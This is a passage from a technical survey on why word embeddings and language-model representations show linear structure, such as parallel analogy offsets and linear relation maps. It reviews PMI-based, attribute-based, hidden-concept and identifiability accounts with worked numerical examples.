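"Easy" and "lucky" have different neighbours, but the factors are the same. Both offsets have a dot product of 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) with the context vector for "of", −2.30 (the logarithm of 0.1) with the vector for "very", and 0 with the other two. If the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector, and those vectors span the space, the offsets must be equal. If the factors for "lucky" were 16 and 0.01 instead of 4 and 0.1, their logarithms would double, and the offset for "lucky" would be parallel to the one for "easy" but twice as long.

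In real counts, the factors for some words differ between the two pairs. For example, "way" often follows "easiest" but rarely "luckiest", which goes better with "man" or "person". Each such difference adds something to the offset that is specific to the pair. The cosines measured in word2vec vectors suggest that these specific parts make up most of an offset's squared length.

The dot products also only approximate PMI. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, trained skip-gram on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings chosen to make the approximation as close as possible. They also computed each word's vector directly from the PMI values. For the 10,000 most common words, the two versions had an average correlation of 0.64.

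### Three attempts to justify the ratios

Equal factors are an assumption about language, and three groups tried to derive the parallelogram from something more basic or more exact.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) modeled a text as a random walk through a space in which each word has a hidden vector, so that words with nearby vectors tend to occur together. If the hidden vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI, and small violations of the equal ratios have little effect. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would make all the main patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas their strengths vary widely in the table for Wikipedia.

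Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), gave an exact condition for one constant offset to fit a set of word pairs. It uses a shifted version of PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which must have the same value for "easy" and "easiest" as for "lucky" and "luckiest". It must also be the same for "easy" and "lucky" as for "easiest" and "luckiest", and the four words must lie in one plane. In effect, csPMI takes the place of distance, and the condition describes a flat four-sided figure with equal opposite sides, which is a parallelogram. The requirement of a single plane is the weakest part, because four points in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never share one. Fournier and Dunbar consider it unlikely, given how far from parallel real offsets are.

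Allen and Hospedales, in *Analogies Explained* (2019), used paraphrases instead. One set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to appear around both. For superlatives, the two sets are {easy, luckiest} and {easiest, lucky}. Allen and Hospedales showed that

PMI(luckiest) = PMI(lucky) + PMI(easiest) − PMI(easy) + paraphrase error + dependence errors

where PMI(w) is the list of a word's PMI values with all context words. The paraphrase error compares the surroundings of the two sets, and the dependence errors measure how far the words within each set fail to occur independently. The equation is always true, because the error terms make up any difference. It becomes an explanation only if the errors are small.

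Fournier and Dunbar checked this with the word pairs in BATS. In their Wikipedia sample, the words in only 16% of the sets ever occurred together within a five-word window, so the paraphrase error was undefined for most analogies. Yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window did about as well on BATS as expected. If "easy" and "luckiest" never occurred near each other in the text, training is unlikely to have relied on the words that surround the pair.

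For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar compared the correct paraphrase with all other pairs of common words, about 100 million. If paraphrasing explained the analogies, the correct pair should be among the closest. Its average rank was in the millions for nearly every relation, and about 7.8 million for regular plurals. The results cover 30 of the 40 BATS relations, and the ten missing ones include comparatives and superlatives.

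The vectors were learned from this corpus, so an explanation of their geometry has to work with what it contains, even though a larger corpus would have fewer missing counts and the paraphrases might hold better in unlimited text. Fournier and Dunbar also warn that a theory of why the analogy test succeeds may not be a theory of parallel offsets, since the test can succeed without them.

### Words as bundles of attributes

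Korchinski and colleagues derive the equal ratios instead of assuming them. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal or an adjective, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others.

Suppose that one attribute of a word is whether it is a superlative, and that two words with the same value for this attribute occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words with different values half as often. Then "easiest" occurs three times as often as "easy" near superlatives and a third as often near other words. The same ratios hold for "luckiest" and "lucky", because the words' other attributes contribute separate factors that cancel.

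Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, with one term per attribute. The superlative always changes this sum by 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) or −1.10. Without the logarithm, the size of the change also depends on the word's other attributes. If a second attribute works the same way, going from "easy" to "easiest" raises the ratio p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) by 1.5, from 0.75 to 2.25, when that second attribute matches the context word, but only by 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75, when it doesn't. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and found that vectors computed from the logarithms did better on Mikolov's questions than vectors computed from the plain ratios.

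In the model, the offsets are exactly equal once the vectors have about one dimension per attribute. With eight attributes and all 256 possible words, accuracy on analogies reaches 100% at eight dimensions. The result also holds when random noise is added to the counts. In a test with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removes more than 97% of the table, and accuracy remained excellent.

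The model also explains an odd finding by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), that analogies survive the removal of all text in which the two words of a pair occur together. In the model with 256 words, the table has 65,536 entries, and the pairs that differ only in a given attribute account for 256 of them. The direction for that attribute comes from how all the words with it co-occur with the whole vocabulary, so losing 0.4% of the entries changes little. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on Wikipedia counts and found a minimal loss of accuracy. This is a difficulty for the csPMI condition, because csPMI has no finite value for two words that never occur together.

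Independence is the model's weakest assumption. The effect of a superlative depends on the adjective, as in "easiest way" and "luckiest man", and this dependence is not the kind of random noise that Korchinski and colleagues added. They mention hierarchical attributes and words with several meanings as other complications. The model also predicts exactly equal offsets, but real offsets have a mean cosine of about 0.3.

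The theory does suggest which analogies a model should learn first. An attribute with a strong effect on neighbouring words produces a strong pattern in the table, and vectors with few dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) had already derived formulas for how word2vec-like models learn during training. Korchinski and colleagues credit them with observing that the strongest patterns already separate aspects of meaning, and that analogies become more accurate as the vectors gain dimensions.

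*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to models that predict the next token, and also finds that concepts correspond to the main patterns in the training data. In its simplified setting, reweighting the errors makes the model learn all patterns at the same time. The order in which analogies appear may therefore depend on the loss function as well as the text. The formulas are exact only for squared error, which language models don't normally use as their loss.

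### Hidden concepts and next-token prediction

A transformer predicts a token from everything before it, so counts of neighbouring words explain little about it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the next-token formula, with a hidden state f(x) for the text and an output vector g(y) for each token.

They assume that every token corresponds to one combination of binary concepts. A text fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". They derive parallel offsets from this in two ways.

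The first derivation uses texts that don't indicate whether the next adjective will be a superlative. Suppose every adjective takes its superlative form one time in ten. After any such text, the odds of "easiest" over "easy" are then 1 to 9, and so are those of "luckiest" over "lucky". The log-odds equal the dot product of the hidden state f(x) with the offset, so this product is −2.2 for both offsets. If this is true for all such texts, the two offsets agree in every direction that these texts' hidden states span, though they can differ in other directions.

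The derivation needs more than a well-trained model. In this framework, when a text fixes the topic as luck, "easy" and "easiest" both have probability zero, so the data don't determine the odds between them. The theorem still requires the model to get these odds right. It also requires the odds to be the same across topics, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is strict for real language.

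Their second derivation therefore uses texts that do fix the concept. After "Of all the exams I sat, this was the", the model should give "easy" a probability close to zero, which requires a large positive dot product between f(x) and the offset. After "The exam was quite", it requires a large negative one. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. For an offset Δ, with f₁ as the hidden state when the text demands a superlative and f₀ as the hidden state when it rules one out, the loss is

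exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

Making Δ longer keeps lowering the loss, so training never reaches an endpoint. But wherever Δ starts, its direction approaches the one that best separates f₁ from f₀. For f₁ = (1, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1), that direction is (1, 0). If the offset for "easy" starts at (0, 2) and the one for "lucky" at (1, −1), both turn towards (1, 0) and become parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for gradient descent, the standard training method, which takes small steps that reduce the loss. If the hidden states are also trained, starting at right angles and with suitable lengths, f₁ − f₀ becomes parallel to the offsets too.

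The proof describes the limit of endless training, which can take a long time to approach. In the example, the useful part of the offset grows only with the logarithm of training time. Suppose each adjective's offset also starts with a component of length 1 that is orthogonal to both hidden states, and that the two adjectives' components are orthogonal to each other. Training on this loss never removes these components. The cosine between the offsets is 0.5 when their shared part has length 1, and 0.96 when it has length 5. If training stopped early, the offsets would be only partly parallel, as measured offsets are.

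A bigger simplification is that f₁ and f₀ are the same for all adjectives. In real text, the contexts where "easiest" appears rather than "easy" differ from those where "luckiest" appears rather than "lucky", so the separation problem differs somewhat from pair to pair.

Jiang and colleagues simulated the complete training problem with small sets of concepts. The model learned a separate vector for every context and every token. The table shows average cosines between offsets for the same concept.

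| Simulation | Between output offsets | Between context offsets | Output with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 concepts, everything present | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, up to 100 patterns of known and open concepts | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations without a token | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations without a token | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

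The output offsets stay nearly parallel even when many combinations of concepts have no token, as in real vocabularies, and when the concepts depend on each other, which violates the condition of the first derivation. However, the dependence was mild, with all conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, while some concepts in language almost rule each other out. The simulated model also looked up each context's vector in a table, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the words.

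Jiang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on the 27 lists of word pairs from Park and colleagues, which include superlatives. Offsets within a concept were more similar than offsets from different concepts, but they give no separate figure for superlatives. They also tested whether contexts match output vectors as predicted. The difference between the hidden states of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was most similar to the offsets from French to Spanish words and to those of related language pairs.

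A harder test used pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as one about a man who couldn't lift his son because he was "so weak" and the same sentence with "so heavy". The average cosine between the hidden-state difference and the matching offset was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched offsets. Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for their theory. The average has the predicted sign, but a cosine of 0.042 means the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the simulations had suggested values well above 0.6.

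Even if linear structure follows from the objective and gradient descent, it may not develop reliably. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial task first learned individual facts, then how to combine them, and only later how to draw analogies, once the vectors of different categories had lined up. Whether they reached this last stage depended heavily on the data and on training settings such as weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters. Larger models were not consistently better at drawing analogies.

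### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

All these derivations need pairs whose members differ in a regular way. No single attribute separates both Miles Davis from the trumpet and Carol Jantsch from the tuba, and companies and their CEOs are even less regular. Ravfogel and colleagues show how such relations could be linear even if every fact is random.

In their setting, a transformer with one layer reads a subject and a relation and has to name the object. Each relation pairs every subject with a different object, chosen at random. Their construction has four steps:

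1. Each possible object gets a code, a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1, chosen so that no two codes are too similar.
2. The subject's vector is made of blocks, one per relation, and each block holds the code of the right answer.
3. Attention copies the subject's vector to the position of the relation, whose own vector holds the relation's number.
4. A small feed-forward network keeps the block with that number and sets all others to zero.

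Suppose the code for the trumpet is (1, −1, 1) and the code for Illinois is (−1, −1, 1). With instrument as relation 1 and birthplace as relation 2, the vector for Miles Davis is (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1). For each block, the network computes a penalty p, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the requested one. It then replaces each number z in the block by

max(z − p, 0) − max(−z − p, 0)

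If p is 0, this returns z unchanged. If p is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because z is always between −1 and 1. Asking for relation 1 therefore leaves (1, −1, 1), the trumpet.

In this construction, every relation has an exact linear map, with b = 0 and a matrix W that copies one block and ignores the rest. The offset from subject to object is not constant, because each subject's blocks are different. With the relation fixed, the network is linear in the subject, which is the property the LRE measures. It is not jointly linear in the subject and the relation, because it has to switch between blocks.

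For N subjects and R relations, the subject's vector needs 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that comes to 1,153, or about 72 for each of the subject's 16 facts. Trained networks needed fewer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 65,536 such random facts, and 128 dimensions were enough for all of them. When they fixed the subject vectors at random values and trained only the rest, the model needed 512 dimensions.

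They also checked whether the trained networks used the predicted mechanism. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects found the right objects for other subjects almost perfectly. With random fixed vectors, the map did no better than chance. They then froze the network, invented new facts and computed subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned to select information from a subject vector rather than memorise answers.

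With 48 dimensions, which was too few, the networks answered 59% of questions correctly. Of their wrong answers, 84% were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as the birthplace instead of the instrument. If the errors were random, that figure would be 0.37%.

### Probes on five pretrained models

To see whether real models store facts like this, Ravfogel and colleagues used Claude to compile 4,610 well-known people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them and their attributes. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the subject's hidden state to the output vector of the answer's first token and tested it on new subjects. The table shows how often the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary, with the best layer and the total number of layers in brackets.

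| Category | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.58 (24/24) | 0.62 (12/16) | 0.65 (28/32) | 0.66 (36/40) | 0.66 (12/40) |
| Companies | 0.52 (24/24) | 0.47 (16/16) | 0.51 (24/32) | 0.59 (36/40) | 0.50 (40/40) |
| Buildings | 0.49 (24/24) | 0.37 (16/16) | 0.46 (32/32) | 0.59 (40/40) | 0.45 (40/40) |
| Programming languages | 0.48 (24/24) | 0.45 (8/16) | 0.48 (8/32) | 0.55 (12/40) | 0.47 (12/40) |
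| Films | 0.33 (24/24) | 0.34 (12/16) | 0.40 (28/32) | 0.46 (36/40) | 0.37 (16/40) |

The map thus predicts a third to two thirds of the answers correctly, far more than guessing from the whole vocabulary would. Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer about 50% to 80% of the way through the network, but its position varies much more in the table, where it is the last layer in 11 of the 25 cases.

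These late peaks may help explain why the LRE stops working in GPT-J's later layers. Many attributes in these newer models remain readable through the final layers, so the LRE more likely fails because the model copies attributes to later positions than because it erases them.

A probe can also succeed without finding a stored fact. A person's name often indicates their gender, language and country, and a trained map can learn such associations from other names. The probes did fairly well even before the first layer. Averaged over models, their mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right token is always first, 0.5 if it is always second) for people was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer. For films, it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. These increases show that the layers add information, but not how much of it the model retrieved as a fact.

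Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They kept only the facts that each model itself answered correctly. The maps gave the correct answer for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing a relation's most common answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the maps scored 85% for the languages a person speaks and 30% for their place of birth.

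These probes test the theory only indirectly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the selecting network causally only in their artificial models. For the pretrained models, they have only a correlation between hidden states and answers. In the theory, the subject's input vector already contains the answers, whereas pretrained models build up much of the information over several layers. This may be partly because most names consist of several tokens, which a model must combine before it can identify the person.

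A small experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues supports this. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about the same 42 relations, and their maps found 71% of the answers before the layer and 52% after it. With a single token for each name, the figure was above 97%. Real models don't have a single token for each name, and their early layers may do what the construction leaves to the input vectors.

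The theory also has to explain why linear maps fail for some relations. Random facts with 4,096 different objects can be perfectly linear, so a large number of possible CEOs doesn't by itself rule out a linear map. Limited space in the hidden state might explain the failures. For a million subjects, the construction uses about 120 numbers per relation, so a hidden state with 4,096 numbers would have room for only 34 relations. Trained networks pack facts more tightly, but at some point a model would have to store the less important relations elsewhere. If those are the relations that text rarely mentions, this would fit the link between linearity and corpus frequency.

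### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts based on word counts and hidden concepts fit inflection best. They predict parallel offsets, and inflection is where the offsets pass the comparison with shuffled pairs. Stored answers better explain facts such as a person's instrument, where a linear map can work even though no constant offset does. Capitals could involve both, with a shared offset from countries to capitals and a stored part that identifies the specific capital, such as Paris. This would explain why offsets to the wrong capitals are almost as parallel as offsets to the right ones.

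But GPT-J's good linear map for superlatives doesn't show which account is right, because a model could also store "luckiest" in the vector for "lucky", like any other fact. To help decide, one could train two small transformers, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without any passage that contains both words of a pair. If superlatives follow from regular use, the map from "lucky" to "luckiest" should remain in the second model, as the analogies did in word vectors. That model should fail to name a person's instrument, because it would never have seen the two together.

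Invented adjectives would allow a stricter test. Suppose a model often reads that the superlative of "blick" is "dovest" and the superlative of "dov" is "rentest", with all the pairs chosen arbitrarily. Once the model has memorised the pairs, the theory of stored answers predicts that one affine map will fit them all, including those not used to compute it. The offsets should be no more parallel than the difference between the two classes of words would make them. If the map worked only for regular superlatives, the regularity of English, rather than a general way of storing answers, would explain its success on "lucky".

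## Theory: does linearity belong to the model or to its predictions?

Two models can make the same predictions even though the angles between their offsets differ, as the example with the tripled coordinate showed. An angle measured in one model may therefore be specific to that model. Marconato and colleagues ask whether models with the same next-token probabilities must all share linear properties, such as parallel offsets or one affine map for a whole relation.

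If linearity belongs to the predictions, any model trained to make those predictions will have it. Otherwise, something besides the predictions must produce it. Identifiability theory studies such questions by asking how far a statistical model's outputs determine its internal parts.

### What equal probabilities determine

Take two models that give the same probability to every token after every text. Their final hidden states are f(x) and f′(x), and their output vectors, measured from a reference token, are g₀(y) and g₀′(y). Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so

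f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y)

for every text x and token y. Now choose d tokens, where d is the number of dimensions, and write their vectors g₀(y) as the columns of a matrix K. Do the same for the other model to get K′. Then Kᵀf(x) = K′ᵀf′(x), and if K has an inverse,

f(x) = Cf′(x), with C = (Kᵀ)⁻¹K′ᵀ

The matrix C doesn't depend on the text, so it converts every final state of one model into the corresponding state of the other. If the final states also span the whole space, C has an inverse, and g₀(y) = (Cᵀ)⁻¹g₀′(y).

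Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for a large family of models. The diversity condition requires both the final states and the output vectors to fill the space. Roeder and colleagues imposed it on both models, but Marconato and colleagues need it for only one. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 output vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough to fill the space, though the number alone doesn't guarantee that they do.

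Models would need unlimited data and computing power to predict identical probabilities. Roeder and colleagues therefore also trained models on limited data, and found that the models' vectors came closer to being equal up to a linear map as the models and datasets grew.

### Equal probabilities, different angles

Without the diversity condition, models that make the same predictions can differ in more ways. Suppose that the final states of a three-dimensional model always have a third coordinate of zero. In model A, the output vectors also have a third coordinate of zero, and both superlative offsets are (1, 2, 0). Model B is the same except that the vector for "easiest" has a third coordinate of 5 and the one for "luckiest" has −5.

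| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 5) |
| Offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, −5) |
| Log-odds of both pairs, final state (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Log-odds of both pairs, final state (−3, 0.5, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Cosine between the offsets | 1 | −0.67 |

The dot product of the offsets in model B is 1 + 4 − 25 = −20, and each has a squared length of 30, so the cosine is −20/30 and the offsets are 132 degrees apart. The models still make the same predictions on every text, because the third coordinate of every final state is zero and cancels the third coordinate of the offsets.

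The causal inner product of Park and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. It protects against changes in which one matrix acts on all the output vectors, but here only two words' vectors changed. It could even make the problem worse, because it gives more weight to directions in which the vocabulary varies little. If two words out of 32,000 have a third coordinate and the first two coordinates have a variance of about 1, the cosine in model B falls to almost −1.

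Hidden states can differ in the same way. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Since their first coordinates are equal, the first coordinate of a hidden state shifts all three scores equally and doesn't affect the probabilities. Adding a wave to that coordinate bends straight lines of hidden states into curves, so no linear map turns the old states into the new ones.

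### The parts of the vectors that matter

To handle such cases, Marconato and colleagues separate the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities from the rest. Let H be the space that the final states span, and let G be the space that the output vectors span when measured from the reference token. Projecting G onto H gives a subspace M, and projecting H onto G gives a subspace N. Then

f(x)·g₀(y) = (P_M f(x))·(P_N g₀(y))

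where P_M and P_N stand for projection onto M and N. The parts of the final states outside M, and of the output vectors outside N, make no difference. In models A and B, M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates.

Their main theorem is that two models give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect these parts. One map turns the projected final states of one model into those of the other, and a second does the same for the projected output vectors. Together, the maps leave all dot products unchanged. Outside M and N, the two models can differ in any way.

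The two models can have different numbers of dimensions, but M must have the same number in both. Marconato and colleagues call M's number of dimensions the effective complexity. Model B has three dimensions but an effective complexity of two, so a two-dimensional model could make the same predictions.

### When offsets are parallel

For offsets, the result takes a simple form. Write u for g(easiest) − g(easy) and v for g(luckiest) − g(lucky). Marconato and colleagues prove that u and v are parallel within N, meaning that P_N u = βP_N v for some non-zero number β, exactly when

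log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = β log [p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x)]

for every text x.

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the next-token formula, the equation means that f(x)·u = βf(x)·v. This is the same as f(x)·w = 0, where w = u − βv.
2. The vector w is a combination of differences between output vectors, so it lies in G. Therefore only the projection of f(x) onto G contributes to the product f(x)·w.
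3. The projections of all final states onto G span N. So f(x)·w is zero for every text exactly when w is perpendicular to N, which means that P_N u = βP_N v.

The vector w is (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, 10) in model B. Both vectors are perpendicular to the plane N, so the offsets are parallel within N in both models.

For the four words, this means that if we plot the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" against those of "luckiest" over "lucky", with one point for every possible text, all the points must lie on a straight line through the origin. If a model gives "easy" and "easiest" equal probability after some text, it must also give "lucky" and "luckiest" equal probability. After "happy-go-", a model should make "lucky" vastly more likely than "luckiest". If β is 1, it must also make "easy" more likely than "easiest" by the same factor, although neither word fits.

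Real models are unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, because "happy-go-" makes "lucky" more likely for reasons unrelated to superlatives. It would be useful to measure how far the points deviate from a line. This requires only token probabilities, so one could do it without access to a model's internal vectors, as long as all four words are single tokens.

The proof doesn't use the meanings of the words. Marconato and colleagues note that four random strings such as "1fv0sywi" could also have parallel offsets. They suggest that proportional log-odds between meaningful words probably reflect regularities in human writing. Distribution-equivalent models all have the same log-odds, so either all of them have offsets that are parallel within N or none do.

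### A definition of relational linearity

Marconato and colleagues define relational linearity using only final states and output vectors. A text s comes first, then a question q, and the model predicts the answer. For example, the text could be "All roads lead to Rome", the question "What is the written language?" and the answer "English". Write f(s) for the final state after the text alone and f(s, q) for the final state after both. The model linearly represents the question on a subspace Γ if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

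P_Γ f(s, q) = P_Γ (Af(s) + a)

The subspace Γ contains the directions that distinguish the answers of interest, such as g(English) − g(Italian), and researchers can choose it to suit their question. If Γ contains only differences between superlatives, the map has to give the right odds of "luckiest" over "easiest", but it can give the wrong odds of "luckiest" over "lucky". If Γ also contains the offsets from adjectives to their superlatives, the map has to get both right.

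This map starts from the final layer and has to work for every text, including those with no superlative, whereas the LRE usually starts from a middle layer and has to work only for a sample of subjects.

Like any shared affine map, this one gives a linear probe. If the differences between the candidate answers lie in Γ, each candidate y has the probe weights

w_y = Aᵀg(y) and b_y = a·g(y)

and applying a softmax to the scores w_y·f(s) + b_y gives exactly the model's probabilities among the candidates. Valer and colleagues tested this probing property on Llama and Gemma, using middle layers as well.

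For example, suppose the question is "Is the text written in English?", with g(yes) = (1, 0) and g(no) = (0, 0). Let A have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let a = (−1, 0). The weights for "yes" are (2, 1) with a constant of −1, and those for "no" are all zero. A text with f(s) = (1, 1) gets log-odds of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, or 7.4 to 1 for "yes". A text with f(s) = (−1, 0) gets −3, or about 20 to 1 for "no".

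Marconato and colleagues also connect the definition to steering, which means adding a vector to f(s) to change one answer while leaving others alone. One might want to change the answer about English without changing whether the text contains a plus sign. This works only if the answer about English depends on a direction that isn't a combination of the directions behind the other answers. If two other answers depend on the first and second coordinates and this one depends on their sum, no vector can change it alone. (The condition in their proof is enough when there is one other question, but it would wrongly allow this case with two.)

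### All or none

Suppose that the diversity condition holds, that both models have the same number of dimensions and that f(s, q) = Af(s) + a in one of them. Replacing f with Cf′ and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

f′(s, q) = C⁻¹ACf′(s) + C⁻¹a

so the other model also has an affine map for the question. If A is the identity, so is C⁻¹AC, and a constant offset remains a constant offset. If A is the rotation from one weekday to the next, the circle of weekdays may become an ellipse, but C⁻¹AC still leads back to the start after seven steps.

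The "all or none" theorem extends this to models without diversity, under two conditions. Γ must lie within N, so that the directions that distinguish the answers affect the probabilities. The parts of f(s) that the map uses must lie within M, so that they affect the model's predictions right after s, before the question. If both conditions hold, every distribution-equivalent model linearly represents the question on a corresponding subspace, and can also be probed for the answer.

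The condition on f(s) matters because two models can give the same probabilities when only one of them has the linear property. Suppose three texts have final states that differ only in the third coordinate, with the values 0, 1 and 2, and that every output vector has 0 as its third coordinate. Suppose also that when a yes-or-no question follows each text, the log-odds of "yes" are 0, 1 and 2. An affine map then takes the final states to the log-odds. Another model could cube the third coordinate of every final state without changing any probability. Its values would be 0, 1 and 8, and no affine map takes these to 0, 1 and 2.

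The theorem covers only final states, so it doesn't apply directly to LREs that start from a middle layer. In principle, another network could scramble its hidden states in a middle layer and unscramble them in the next without changing its predictions. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether a model with GPT-J's predictions would also have GPT-J's good LRE for superlatives.

The result also requires the models to have the same tokens, so it can't be used to compare GPT-J with LLaMA. Marconato and colleagues think a similar result might hold for the tokens that two models share, but they haven't proved it.

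### Why whole offsets look parallel

The theory guarantees only that offsets that are parallel within N in one model are also parallel within N in any equivalent model. Yet researchers have repeatedly found parallel offsets in the full space, often using principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large differences outside N, such as those in the third coordinates of model B, would dominate these plots and hide the parallel lines. Since the lines are visible, the parts outside N must usually be small, although the predictions don't require this.

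They suggest two explanations. Developers may happen to choose a number of dimensions for which the diversity condition holds. N is then the whole space, and every equivalent model with that many dimensions has the same parallel offsets. Alternatively, the training method or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models.

The diversity condition can explain only exactly parallel offsets, because an invertible matrix can greatly change the cosine between roughly parallel ones. So even if the condition holds, equal predictions don't explain why ordinary cosines are often well above zero, and training or architecture must be part of the reason.

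When a model trains on one text by gradient descent, each output vector changes by a multiple of that text's final state. If the final states are all zero in the third coordinate, these updates leave that coordinate of every output vector at its small random starting value, and weight decay, if used, shrinks it further. Ordinary training would therefore be very unlikely to produce model B, even though that model makes the same predictions as model A. The theory of Jiang and colleagues also describes how gradient descent could make offsets parallel within the directions that affect predictions.

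### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues note that a model of this form also cannot match real text exactly, because it gives every possible sequence a positive probability, while some sequences never occur.

A model's log-odds could be extremely close to proportional while its offsets point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the third coordinate of the final states is sometimes 0.001 instead of always zero. The diversity condition can then hold, strictly speaking, and the offsets (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −5) are no longer parallel in any relevant subspace. But the log-odds of the two pairs still differ by only 0.01, too little to notice in practice.

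In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied whether models with similar predictions must have similar vectors. They proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions, averaged over inputs, can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects the models' hidden states.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. The output vectors end at different points on a circle centred at the origin, and each input's hidden state is closest in direction to the correct label's output vector. To make the other model, they exchange the labels' directions and move the hidden states along with them. Each input keeps its correct label, but labels that were neighbours on the circle may now be far apart. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more certain of the correct labels,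 so their predictions converge while the hidden states don't move.

The table shows a simulation of this. The mean canonical correlation measures how well linear maps can match the two sets of hidden states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Length of output vectors | Divergence between predictions | Mean canonical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
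| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is possible because unlikely tokens contribute very little to the divergence. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the divergence rises by less than 0.00001, but the token's log-odds against a likely word differ by 6.9. The condition for parallel offsets covers texts like "happy-go-", where "easy" and "easiest" are both very unlikely. The usual training objective is closely related to this divergence, so it only weakly penalizes errors in such log-odds.

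Nielsen and colleagues found a similar exchange of neighbours in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The hidden states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships after one training run, and between those for automobiles and horses after another. The two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. But the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which isn't small. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can have different vectors, but it doesn't show that this happens in practice when models make nearly identical predictions. The hidden states also had only two dimensions, which all but forced the ten classes to line up around a circle.

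They then looked for a distance between predictions that does guarantee similar vectors. It compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, so one in a million and one in a billion count as very different. For each label, it rescales the log-probabilities and measures how much the gap between the two models varies across inputs. It does the same for each input across labels. The distance depends mostly on the largest of these variations. In the simulation above, it stayed at about 1.32 while the divergence fell almost to zero.

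If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the models' vectors, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. The theorem also has to include every label except one, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

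Larger networks may become more similar on their own. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units to sort points in a plane into 4 to 18 classes. They used 20 random starting points for each size and kept the networks with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar vectors and, as measured by the distance based on log-probabilities, more similar predictions. This fits Roeder and colleagues' earlier finding on capacity and data, but the networks were tiny compared with language models, and their hidden states had only two dimensions.
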